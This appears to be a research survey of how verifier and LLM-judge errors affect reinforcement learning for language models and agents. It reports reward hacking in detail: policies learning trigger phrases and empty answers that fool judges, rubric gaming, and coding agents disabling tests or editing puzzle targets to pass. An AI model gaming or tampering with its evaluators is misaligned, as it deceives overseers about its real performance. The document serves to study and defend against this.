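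With the checker's natural errors, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over uncorrected training across four models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 43.1%. Changing the overturned rejections to passes was less effective, and for three of the four models it was worse than leaving the checker's verdicts unchanged. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points from a similar correction by El Mansouri and colleagues, who estimated the error rates of learned reward models from labelled examples.

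The gains were much larger in an artificial test with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training, but 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. J was positive for both formats, so uncorrected training should have helped if the errors had been random. They weren't fully random, because they depended on the format and identical responses to the same problem always got the same verdict.

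The gains may not come from knowing the error rates. Random errors don't change the average direction of the update on a task, so that direction needs no correction. In theory, the constant that the forward correction adds to every reward doesn't change the average update either. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the constant matters in practice because batches are finite and GRPO clips its updates. When they gave the forward correction wrong values for the false negative rate, between 10% and 30% instead of the true 20%, the results hardly changed. Some of the benefit may come from dropping the division by the group's standard deviation.

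Both corrections also assume that one pair of error rates applies to every response. Suppose the answer key for a mathematics problem contains a wrong answer that the model often gives. The checker rejects every correct solution to that problem and passes the wrong answer, so J is negative there even if it is high on average. The corrections still treat each pass as evidence of success, so they still push the model toward the wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys taken from the model's own errors, and that it failed even with the true error rates.

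### Why some studies find noise harmless and others destructive

*Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested a different kind of noise from Plesner and colleagues, whose findings its title seems to contradict. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a problem came up, so a problem with a reversed group in one step usually had correct verdicts in the next. A wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time and rewards an answer that the model already tends to produce. Gupta and Joshi report that the average score across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. At low error rates, the measured losses from the two kinds of noise are therefore fairly close.

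The amount of training matters too. Plesner and colleagues' runs went through their 374 problems about 33 times, which gave random errors many chances to average out. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes over a much larger set. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, their model had improved by 5.8 points by then, compared with 8.0 for the clean run. If the theory is right, more training would close that gap, but a developer with a fixed budget is left with the smaller gain.

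El Mansouri and colleagues found large losses in runs with a fixed number of passes and a KL penalty, so both a short training budget and the penalty's pull toward the starting model could have contributed. They also left out GRPO's clipping. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noisy training by about six points, which suggests that the training set-up caused part of the damage. The KL penalty could make some of the loss permanent, because further steps don't improve a policy once it has reached a balance between reward and penalty.

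## What happens when the agent can learn to trigger an error?

When a verifier has an exploitable error, its error rate depends on the policy. Suppose the judge that favours detailed summaries passes 60% of the failed flight bookings that end with one, and rejects every other failure. If 1% of the starting policy's failures end with such a summary, the judge's false positive rate is 0.6%, and an audit of 1,000 failures would find about six mistakes. If training raises that share to 90%, the same judge's false positive rate rises to 54%.

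Training will raise the share if the judge passes rollouts with the summary more often than the group's average rollout. On a task that the policy solves 10% of the time, an ordinary attempt passes about 10% of the time and an attempt with the summary at least 60%, so GRPO reinforces the summary. Youden's index J doesn't show this risk. With no false negatives, J starts at 0.994 in this example and can never fall below 0.4, because a real success always receives a higher average reward than a failure with a summary. But the policy controls only its actions, not whether they succeed, and writing a summary is easier than getting the booking right.

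### Planted flaws with known triggers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added flaws to a perfect verifier to see how they affected the policy. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract several decimal numbers. Because a program supplied the right answers, they could corrupt the reward by a chosen rule and still track true accuracy. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. The models began at about 20% accuracy.

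| Error built into the verifier | Qwen, solved after training | OLMo, solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything that contains a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
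| Passes anything that contains the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives did little harm because the models stopped using the notation that the verifier rejected. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, so its false negative rate began close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. OLMo kept answering in English but repeated words, which caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

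Systematic false positives were much more damaging. When the verifier passed near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy stopped improving. The polite-word trigger had a similar effect. The models put the word before their normal working, which remained mostly correct. With the programming-language trigger, the models changed how they solved the problem. They wrote code they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number.

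Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is the average advantage that outputs containing t would receive from a perfect verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage computed from true verdicts. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than their siblings. To test the idea, they trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

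| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the instructions in the prompt | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Announces a check of the working | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| Describes adding to a running total | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

In the first run, the model came to repeat its instructions without answering. The second phrase also tended to appear with worse answers, but it was rarer, and it faded as the model learned to do the task without it. The last two tended to appear with good answers, so training made them more common along with correct working. Accuracy levelled off once the verifier was passing nearly every answer.

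A trigger also has to earn reward reliably. When the programming-language trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't use it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses true verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A better explanation is that each rollout is compared with the others in its group. A trigger that works half the time earns more than the average rollout while the model solves 20% of problems, but less once the model solves more than half of them.

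A policy can't learn to use a trigger it never produces. When the trigger was the name of the programming language, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote it during training and learned as if the verifier were perfect. Triggers can also be hard to produce. When the verifier passed wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, its false positive rate stayed below 30% except for a range around 300, close to the length that answers reach in normal training.

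Another test shows that a verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier passed, so that it accepted wrong answers only on one side of the correct value. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet it produced worse models, especially with OLMo. The policy probably learned to guess consistently too high or too low. The broad pattern of delay, plateau and collapse also appeared with two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, all of these runs used the same kind of arithmetic, and the researchers designed the verifier's flaws.

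### Real judges that pass empty answers

The planted keywords imitate a weakness of real judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language-model judges on ten answers with no mathematical content, such as punctuation marks or phrases that merely announce a solution. GPT-4o passed punctuation-only answers up to 35% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report average false positive rates on such answers of 81% for Llama-3-70B, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1, an early reasoning model.

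Those judges are now old, but some newer ones are no safer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two Qwen models released in 2026, both with their reasoning mode switched off. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone symbol as the correct answer to 85% of 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each empty answer they tried on at most 1.5% of problems.

A policy can find these weaknesses by itself. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the same short opening phrase because the judge passed it. In another study in their survey, Li and colleagues trained against a pass-or-fail judge with ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. Whether training fails can therefore depend on the random seed, even with the same policy and judge.

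Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that improving a judge can make it easier to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, and sent the answers the checker rejected to a small language-model judge. With an off-the-shelf judge, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the checker alone.

They then fine-tuned the judge to recognize correct answers. On difficult cases, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct answers it recognized from 0.49 to 0.62. After about 450 training steps with this judge, the reward surged, but periodic grading by GPT-4o showed no matching improvement, and benchmark accuracy fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long strings of gibberish. GPT-4o can also accept such answers, so its grading may have understated the gap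 between the reward and the actual quality of the answers.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have given a clear warning that the policy would exploit the fine-tuned judge and not the original. In Huang and colleagues' probes, the fine-tuned judge passed 30% of answers made of empty symbols, only slightly more than the original's 24%, and 11% of gibberish answers, about half the original's rate.

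They also trained with a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and saw no reward hacking. The two verifiers of this kind accepted almost none of the trick answers. Both belong to the xVerify family, so their advantage could come from how the developers trained them as much as from skipping the reasoning.

### Which flaw does the policy find first?

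Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation for Huang and colleagues' result. The policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the trigger and the judge then rewards it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the flaw's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per step, 256 in the paper's runs. Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on those responses. In one run, the starting policy made an empty claim of authority in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge passed 61% of these, which gives an exposure of 3.3. The judge passed 90% of responses that merely asserted the answer could be proven, but the starting policy wrote these only 0.6% of the time, so their exposure was 1.4. The policy exploited the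 claims of authority first.

The main experiment used 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer and seven judges. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. The judge's verdict was its only reward. A separate rule-based checker tracked whether the answers were actually correct.

On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too few for exploitation to begin. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of those answers with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's share didn't depend on how readily the judges passed it.

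A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers that fit it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false positive rate in six of these runs, the highest propensity in two, and neither in five.

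The false positive rate does better at the simpler task of predicting whether a pattern gets exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the four core judges, exposure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, and the false positive rate does so 94% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy does so only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but four judges are too few to conclude much about accuracy in general.

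Exposure also predicts when exploitation begins. Doubling it roughly halves the number of steps before the policy starts exploiting a pattern, as one would expect if the policy needs a certain number of rewards to learn it. The patterns exploited in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began. None had an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step.

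The same measure explains why Huang and colleagues' policy was able to exploit the fine-tuned judge. Lyu and colleagues tested individual strings instead of averaging over a class of answers, and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted one symbol on 63% of problems, while the original judge accepted it on only 13%. In the new runs on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three seeds. It exploited the original judge with one seed, the only one in which that judge's highest exposure exceeded 1.92.

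Two further experiments tested predictions that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training. In six runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure gave a different prediction from either propensity or the false positive rate. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the agent would exploit first in all six. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the agent would exploit in three of these runs, and the false positive rate did so in none. In the two runs where they had blocked the pattern the agent originally exploited, another pattern took over with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

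Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the policy adopts the first pattern. In six runs, the policy later adopted a second pattern that the judge passed even more often. Once the first pattern dominates a group, the group's average pass rate approaches that pattern's pass rate, so only a pattern that passes more often can become more common. Auditing only for the first exploit could miss the one that remains at the end of training.

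### Why hard problems made the difference

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time. On easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time, policies did not learn to use even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4. The judges passed the planted patterns about equally often in both sets, so the difference came from how much a policy gained from each false pass.

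If the judge passes a share q of all responses in a group and a share a of those with a given pattern, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Suppose the judge passes a pattern 60% of the time. Early in training, the judges that the policy exploited passed roughly 20% of responses on hard problems and about 65% on easy ones. The pattern's value is then (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4, or +1, on hard problems and (0.6 − 0.65)/0.48, or about −0.1, on easy ones. Training discourages the pattern on easy problems because genuine answers already do better. Multiplying this value by propensity predicts exploitation slightly better than exposure does.

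The comparison between easy and hard problems is imperfect because they also came from different mixtures of sources. The evidence that propensity causes exploitation is only suggestive. Patterns with the largest dose were exploited most often, but the test for a dose effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the 12 exploited runs share just three starting policies. A larger policy might find flaws outside the 14 kinds the researchers knew to look for, and planting patterns by fine-tuning doesn't show how often they arise naturally.

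### Rubrics and partial credit

Many open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, so developers give the judge a list of criteria, called a rubric, and reward the policy for each one it meets. The policy could learn to exploit the judge's errors on any of these criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies on medical and scientific questions and compared the judge's decisions with those of a panel of three stronger judges. With weak judges, the training reward rose sharply, but much of the gain disappeared when the panel graded the same answers.

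Gupta and Joshi report that the weak medical judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the rubric criteria that the panel considered unmet. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65%, so more and more of the apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. These two percentages can't be compared directly with the 10.3%, which is a share of unmet criteria. Typically, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion or only implied what the criterion required.

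A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges comparing the answers without a rubric still preferred the original model's on 78% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A better judge can't fix this, because the rubric, even when applied correctly, leaves out part of what makes an answer good.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how quickly a policy finds a judge's preferences. They added a fixed bonus to a rubric judge's score whenever an answer had a surface feature such as particular words, self-praise or a set layout. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

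The policy generally found a feature sooner when it was more strongly associated with good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, where 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad answers. The ratio was 0.53 for the slowest case and 1.02 for the fastest. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that training amplifies triggers along with correct work. Features that accompany good answers may do less damage at first, but the policy is more likely to pick them up.

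The damage can be hard to measure if another language model supplies the grade treated as true. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to detect the problem.

### When a systematic error does not spread

Some errors have a consistent cause but give the policy little to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests sometimes passed faulty code. Close to half of the extra reward from the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, but false positives' share of the reward did not grow. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests inflated the training reward by about eight points without affecting accuracy on held-out problems.

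This is probably because each missing test was specific to one problem. A bug that passes the tests on one problem rarely helps on another, whereas an empty phrase that a judge wrongly accepts can work on all of them. Training may still reinforce the bug on its own problem, but the effect would barely show in an average over the whole set.

### Agents that can alter their own grader

A policy that can edit files can also earn reward by changing the test. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small coding environment around a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, and it earns the reward if the test passes. A hidden check against the original puzzle shows whether the model actually solved it.

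Only two of eight instruction-tuned models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The other six improved at the puzzle, even though they could have used the same shortcut. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 worked solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model. As is common practice, they had kept only solutions that passed the test. But o4-mini had occasionally tampered with the files when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and those attempts also passed, making up 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples.

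After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, and their real success rate fell. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, despite having seen the same examples. Exposure helps explain the overall result, because fine-tuning made the models more likely to tamper and the test passed every tampered solution, but it doesn't explain why the Llama model hardly cheated.

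The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned from o4-mini's solutions, disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating during reinforcement learning, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. In a separate experiment with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. At 5%, the models began to cheat later than at 10% or 20%, and two of the three also settled at a lower rate of cheating.

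A policy that fails to tamper with its evaluator may still learn to do so later. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and colleagues in which policies first tried to overwrite the evaluator and failed, went back to legitimate solutions, and later succeeded in cheating. This happened most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. One model, Phi-4-mini, eventually hacked in 99.9% of cases and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

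Evidence from more realistic agents comes from evaluations, in which the agents are not being trained. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 frontier models using tools exploited script-based graders at rates from zero to 22.3%. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation began only when at least 0.75% of all responses both showed a pattern and fooled the judge. That threshold comes from a small model doing mathematics and may not apply to agents. If it did, an agent that successfully exploited its grader in 1% of rollouts would exceed it.

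## Does an LLM judge give the same verdict twice?

A language-model judge may return different verdicts on the same rollout, so identical rollouts can receive different rewards. A program that compares two database states normally returns the same verdict each time it grades a rollout.

An LLM judge's verdict on the same trajectory can change between gradings, mainly because of sampling. The judge writes its reasoning and verdict one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution, and a different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different verdict. Verdicts vary more when the case is close. If a judge has a 97% chance of passing a trajectory, five gradings will all agree about 86% of the time. If the chance is 55%, they will all agree only about 7% of the time.

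In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict for that question, but the rate varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight questions, but contradicted its majority verdict more than 20% of the time on eight others.

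Setting the temperature to zero, so that the judge always picks the most likely token, reduced the share of stray verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining stray verdicts to rounding and batching on the provider's servers. However, the main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. If the zero-temperature runs did the same, the order may explain some of them.

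The verdict can also depend on how the judge's prompt is worded. When Yagubyan switched to a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A developer who uses one prompt throughout training won't detect this by repeating the grading, because the same wording affects every repeat.

A judge can be very repeatable and still be swayed by something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the hard answer pairs of JudgeBench, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.979 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.974. But swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen's verdict on 37% of the pairs and Claude's on 2%.

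### Five gradings of each agent trajectory

The most detailed repeat test on agents comes from Wang and colleagues, whose training system is called Agent World Model. For each environment, a language model first generates an application, such as an online shop, and ten tasks for its users. It then writes a database with sample records, the tools that read and change those records, and the comparison code whose output is given to the judge. The full set has 1,000 environments with about 35 tools each. The judge returns one of four labels: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error.

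To test the judge, Wang and colleagues took 100 trajectories that their 8-billion-parameter agent had produced during training. Three models graded each trajectory five times at their default or recommended temperature. Counting "completed" as a pass and everything else as a failure gave these results:

| Judge | Flip rate | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2% | 95.5% | 0.891 |
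| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 91.8% | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.7% | 88.1% | 0.728 |

The flip rate rises with the number of gradings, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of gradings aren't comparable. With two gradings instead of five, GPT-5.1's flip rate would be about 4.5%.

Pairwise agreement avoids this problem by measuring the share of grading pairs whose verdicts match. Five gradings form ten pairs. Six match if the verdicts split four to one, and four match if they split three to two.

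Fleiss' kappa corrects pairwise agreement P for the agreement Pₑ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters because a judge that passes almost everything will usually agree with itself. GPT-5.1's figures imply a chance agreement of about 59%, which corresponds to a judge that passes either 29% or 71% of trajectories. With a raw agreement of 95.5%, its kappa is (0.955 − 0.587)/(1 − 0.587), or 0.891.

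The sample is small, so GPT-5.1's true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. The test also left out GPT-5, the judge that Wang and colleagues used in training. It measured only how often each judge repeated its own verdict, not how often its verdicts matched people's.

Wang and colleagues describe the pass-or-fail version as the actual reward signal, but their reward also gives 0.1 for partial completion. A single mistaken 0.1 among failures does as much harm as a single false pass. Moving from pass-or-fail to all four labels reduced the share of trajectories with unanimous verdicts from 90.8% to 82.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 82% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the extra disagreements are harmless because they are between agent error and environment error, which both receive a reward of zero.

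Other repeat tests on agents report similar results in less detail. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports an alpha above 0.70 for nearly all of its criteria on trajectories from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Judges were most consistent on concrete criteria, such as efficiency (0.934) and tool choice (0.907), and less consistent on plan quality. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) ran an o4-mini judge twice on the same agent actions and found its verdicts largely stable.

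### What unstable verdicts do to a group

Suppose GPT-5.1's stray verdicts were spread evenly, so that each grading had the same chance e of departing from the judge's usual verdict. Two gradings match if both are usual or both are stray:

$$(1-e)^2+e^2 = 0.955$$

This gives an e of about 2.3%, so the chance that a group of sixteen rollouts contains at least one stray verdict is 1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁶, or 31%. With 64 groups per step, about 20 would contain at least one.

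The judge's verdicts were consistent on most trajectories and almost evenly split on a few. The published percentages fit 98 usable trajectories, of which five split four to one and four split three to two. If e were 2.3% on every trajectory, a three-to-two split would occur only about once in 200 trajectories.

How many groups this affects depends on how the undecided trajectories are distributed across tasks, which Wang and colleagues do not report. If they are scattered, about a third of groups will still contain a stray verdict. If they all come from the same few tasks, perhaps because those requests are ambiguous, only about one group in ten will be affected, but those groups will average four or five stray verdicts each. Xin's results for rule-based checkers in mathematics hint at clustering by task. The correlation of errors within a group was 0.53 for the small model described earlier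 and 0.66 in a partial sample from a larger one.

Instability on borderline trajectories can also bias training rather than just add noise. If the judge passes a certain kind of failed trajectory 40% of the time, training will favour that kind on tasks where fewer than 40% of rollouts pass.

Judges that give graded scores can score identical rollouts differently. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave their production judge three byte-identical copies of one output from a computer-use agent. The judge returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three copies the same score. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells verifiers of this kind, and they use the example to argue for turning parts of a judge's rubric into code. This single case doesn't show how often such differences occur.

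GRPO would magnify the small differences between these scores. If the three copies formed a group, dividing by the standard deviation would give them advantages of −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, when each should be zero.

### What voting buys

An obvious remedy is to grade each rollout several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose each grading is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong if two or three gradings are wrong:

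$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

Three votes therefore cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five cut it to 0.9%, though each extra vote adds to the cost of judging. In a group of sixteen, the chance of at least one wrong verdict falls from 81% to 37% with three votes and 13% with five.

Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings helps less than it would if stray verdicts were spread evenly across questions, because they concentrate on borderline cases. In Yagubyan's data, a single grading matched the majority of all 50 gradings 86.6% of the time. If every question had the same chance of a stray verdict, a majority of three would have matched 95% of the time. It matched about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took eleven votes. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching even 90% took fifteen votes. These figures measure only whether the vote settles on the judge's usual answer,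 which may itself be wrong.

Using different models for the votes should help if their mistakes differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

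$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

If the models' errors were independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Its accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, while the expected rate with independent errors is about 0.02%. Adding more models of the same kind would not help much, because at this correlation the formula levels off at about 2.6 votes.

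Changing the prompt or temperature hardly altered the result, and having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem either. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. People also disagree about many of the items, which may exaggerate the problem. But on RewardBench, where the correct answers are clearer, the panel still had only about two effective votes. It was right on 92.7% of items, compared with 95.5% for the best single model, although a developer would need labelled examples to identify that model.

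In Kohli's stable tests, better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall relative to independent voting. Gupta and Joshi describe another method that models the judges' shared errors and beats majority voting on most benchmarks. They found no test of either approach during reinforcement learning.

### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* tries to get more information from each grading by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. An ordinary judge reports only one score, so if it assigns 55% probability to "pass" and 45% to "fail", it still has to return one or the other. With pass as 1 and fail as 0, the weighted average would be 0.55. This score doesn't depend on which final token is sampled, although any reasoning before it can still vary.

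The full method uses a 20-point scale. The result of a single grading is

$$s = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Here p is the probability that the judge gives to score v_g, φ turns that score into a number, and G is the number of points on the scale. The method grades each of several criteria several times and averages all the results. The paper tested each part by showing Gemini 2.5 Flash a successful and a failed attempt at the same Terminal-Bench task and checking which scored higher. The finer scale raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for the criteria individually.

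Increasing the gradings from one to sixteen raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%. If the errors had been independent, a simple majority of fifteen would have been right about 98% of the time. The gap suggests that this judge repeats most of its mistakes. For anyone training agents, this evidence is more direct than Kohli's because it comes from repeated calls to one model on agent trajectories.

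The method is mainly for choosing the best of several finished attempts. The paper also used it as a training reward, but for robots and mathematics problems, not for language agents. On the mathematics problems, GRPO needed about 10% fewer samples with this reward.

A finer scoring scale can break ties when selecting the best attempt. The paper reports that ordinary judges give tied scores in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, which makes it hard to pick a winner. In GRPO, however, if every attempt in a group has failed and partial progress earns nothing, the scores should be tied. Small differences between them would give some of the failures positive advantages.

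### When the usual verdict is wrong

Repeating a grading and taking the majority verdict removes instability, but it leaves any bias that the gradings share and can even strengthen it. Suppose that each time a judge grades a failed flight booking that ends with a detailed summary, it has a 60% chance of wrongly passing it. Taking the majority of five gradings raises that chance to 68%, and taking the majority of 25 raises it to 85%. If the judge instead always passes the same 60% of these bookings and always rejects the rest, majority voting doesn't change any of the verdicts.

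Arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues showed that a policy learns false passes more easily when they occur more consistently. Voting could therefore make a judge's weakness easier to exploit while lowering its flip rate, which would make the judge look more reliable.

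## How accurate are LLM judges of agents' work?

Repeating a grading shows whether a judge is consistent, but checking its accuracy requires a second set of grades, usually from people. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected such grades for web agents. Four language models attempted tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from online shopping to office software. Six experts reviewed the 1,302 trajectories and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects and whether it had repeated itself without making progress.

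None of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%. The best, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. It passed 83% of the successful runs. Its precision was 95% on the basic office tasks of WorkArena, but only 63% on their longer versions in WorkArena++.

About 27% of the runs succeeded, so GPT-4o's results imply a false positive rate of roughly 14%. If the policy solved a task 5% of the time, the same error rates would give a precision of 24%.

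### Newer judges are stricter

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of the same trajectories. The judges that write out an answer had a precision of 77% to 89%, but they recognized only 35% to 65% of the successes. Since 32% of these runs succeeded, the judges' false positive rates must lie between about 2% and 9%, which is lower than GPT-4o's.

Some of the difference between judges comes from the cut-off they use for success. Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability of success, recognized 88% of the successes with a precision of 65% at a cut-off of 0.5. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false passes but miss more of the successes. Side effects were hard for every judge to detect.

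In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the best judge matched human labels on 90.9% of 931 runs across 68 Android apps. They tested combinations of six judging methods and five models, and annotators had labeled 53% of the runs successful. *ParaAgent* (2026) reports that a judge used as the training reward for tool-using agents agreed with human labels 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the question. It concludes that the reward is reliable, but the test covered only 100 trajectories, and an agreement rate doesn't show how many of the errors were false passes.

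### The Universal Verifier

The lowest false positive rates come from a judge that Microsoft researchers built for agents that operate a browser. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, call it the Universal Verifier. It works in stages, with about 65 model calls for a typical run:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone. It doesn't see the trajectory, so it can't adapt the criteria to what the agent did.
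2. The verifier scores the rubric from the text record of the agent's actions.
3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps the few most relevant ones per criterion.
4. It extracts evidence from those screenshots and drops criteria whose conditions did not arise, such as reporting a seat price when no flight was available.
5. It scores the rubric again with this evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. A difference between the two scores can reveal a claim that the agent made up.
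6. It looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
7. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The result includes a process score for how well the agent worked and a separate pass-or-fail verdict on the outcome. If an agent is blocked by a login wall and reports this, it can get full marks for process but still fails on outcome.

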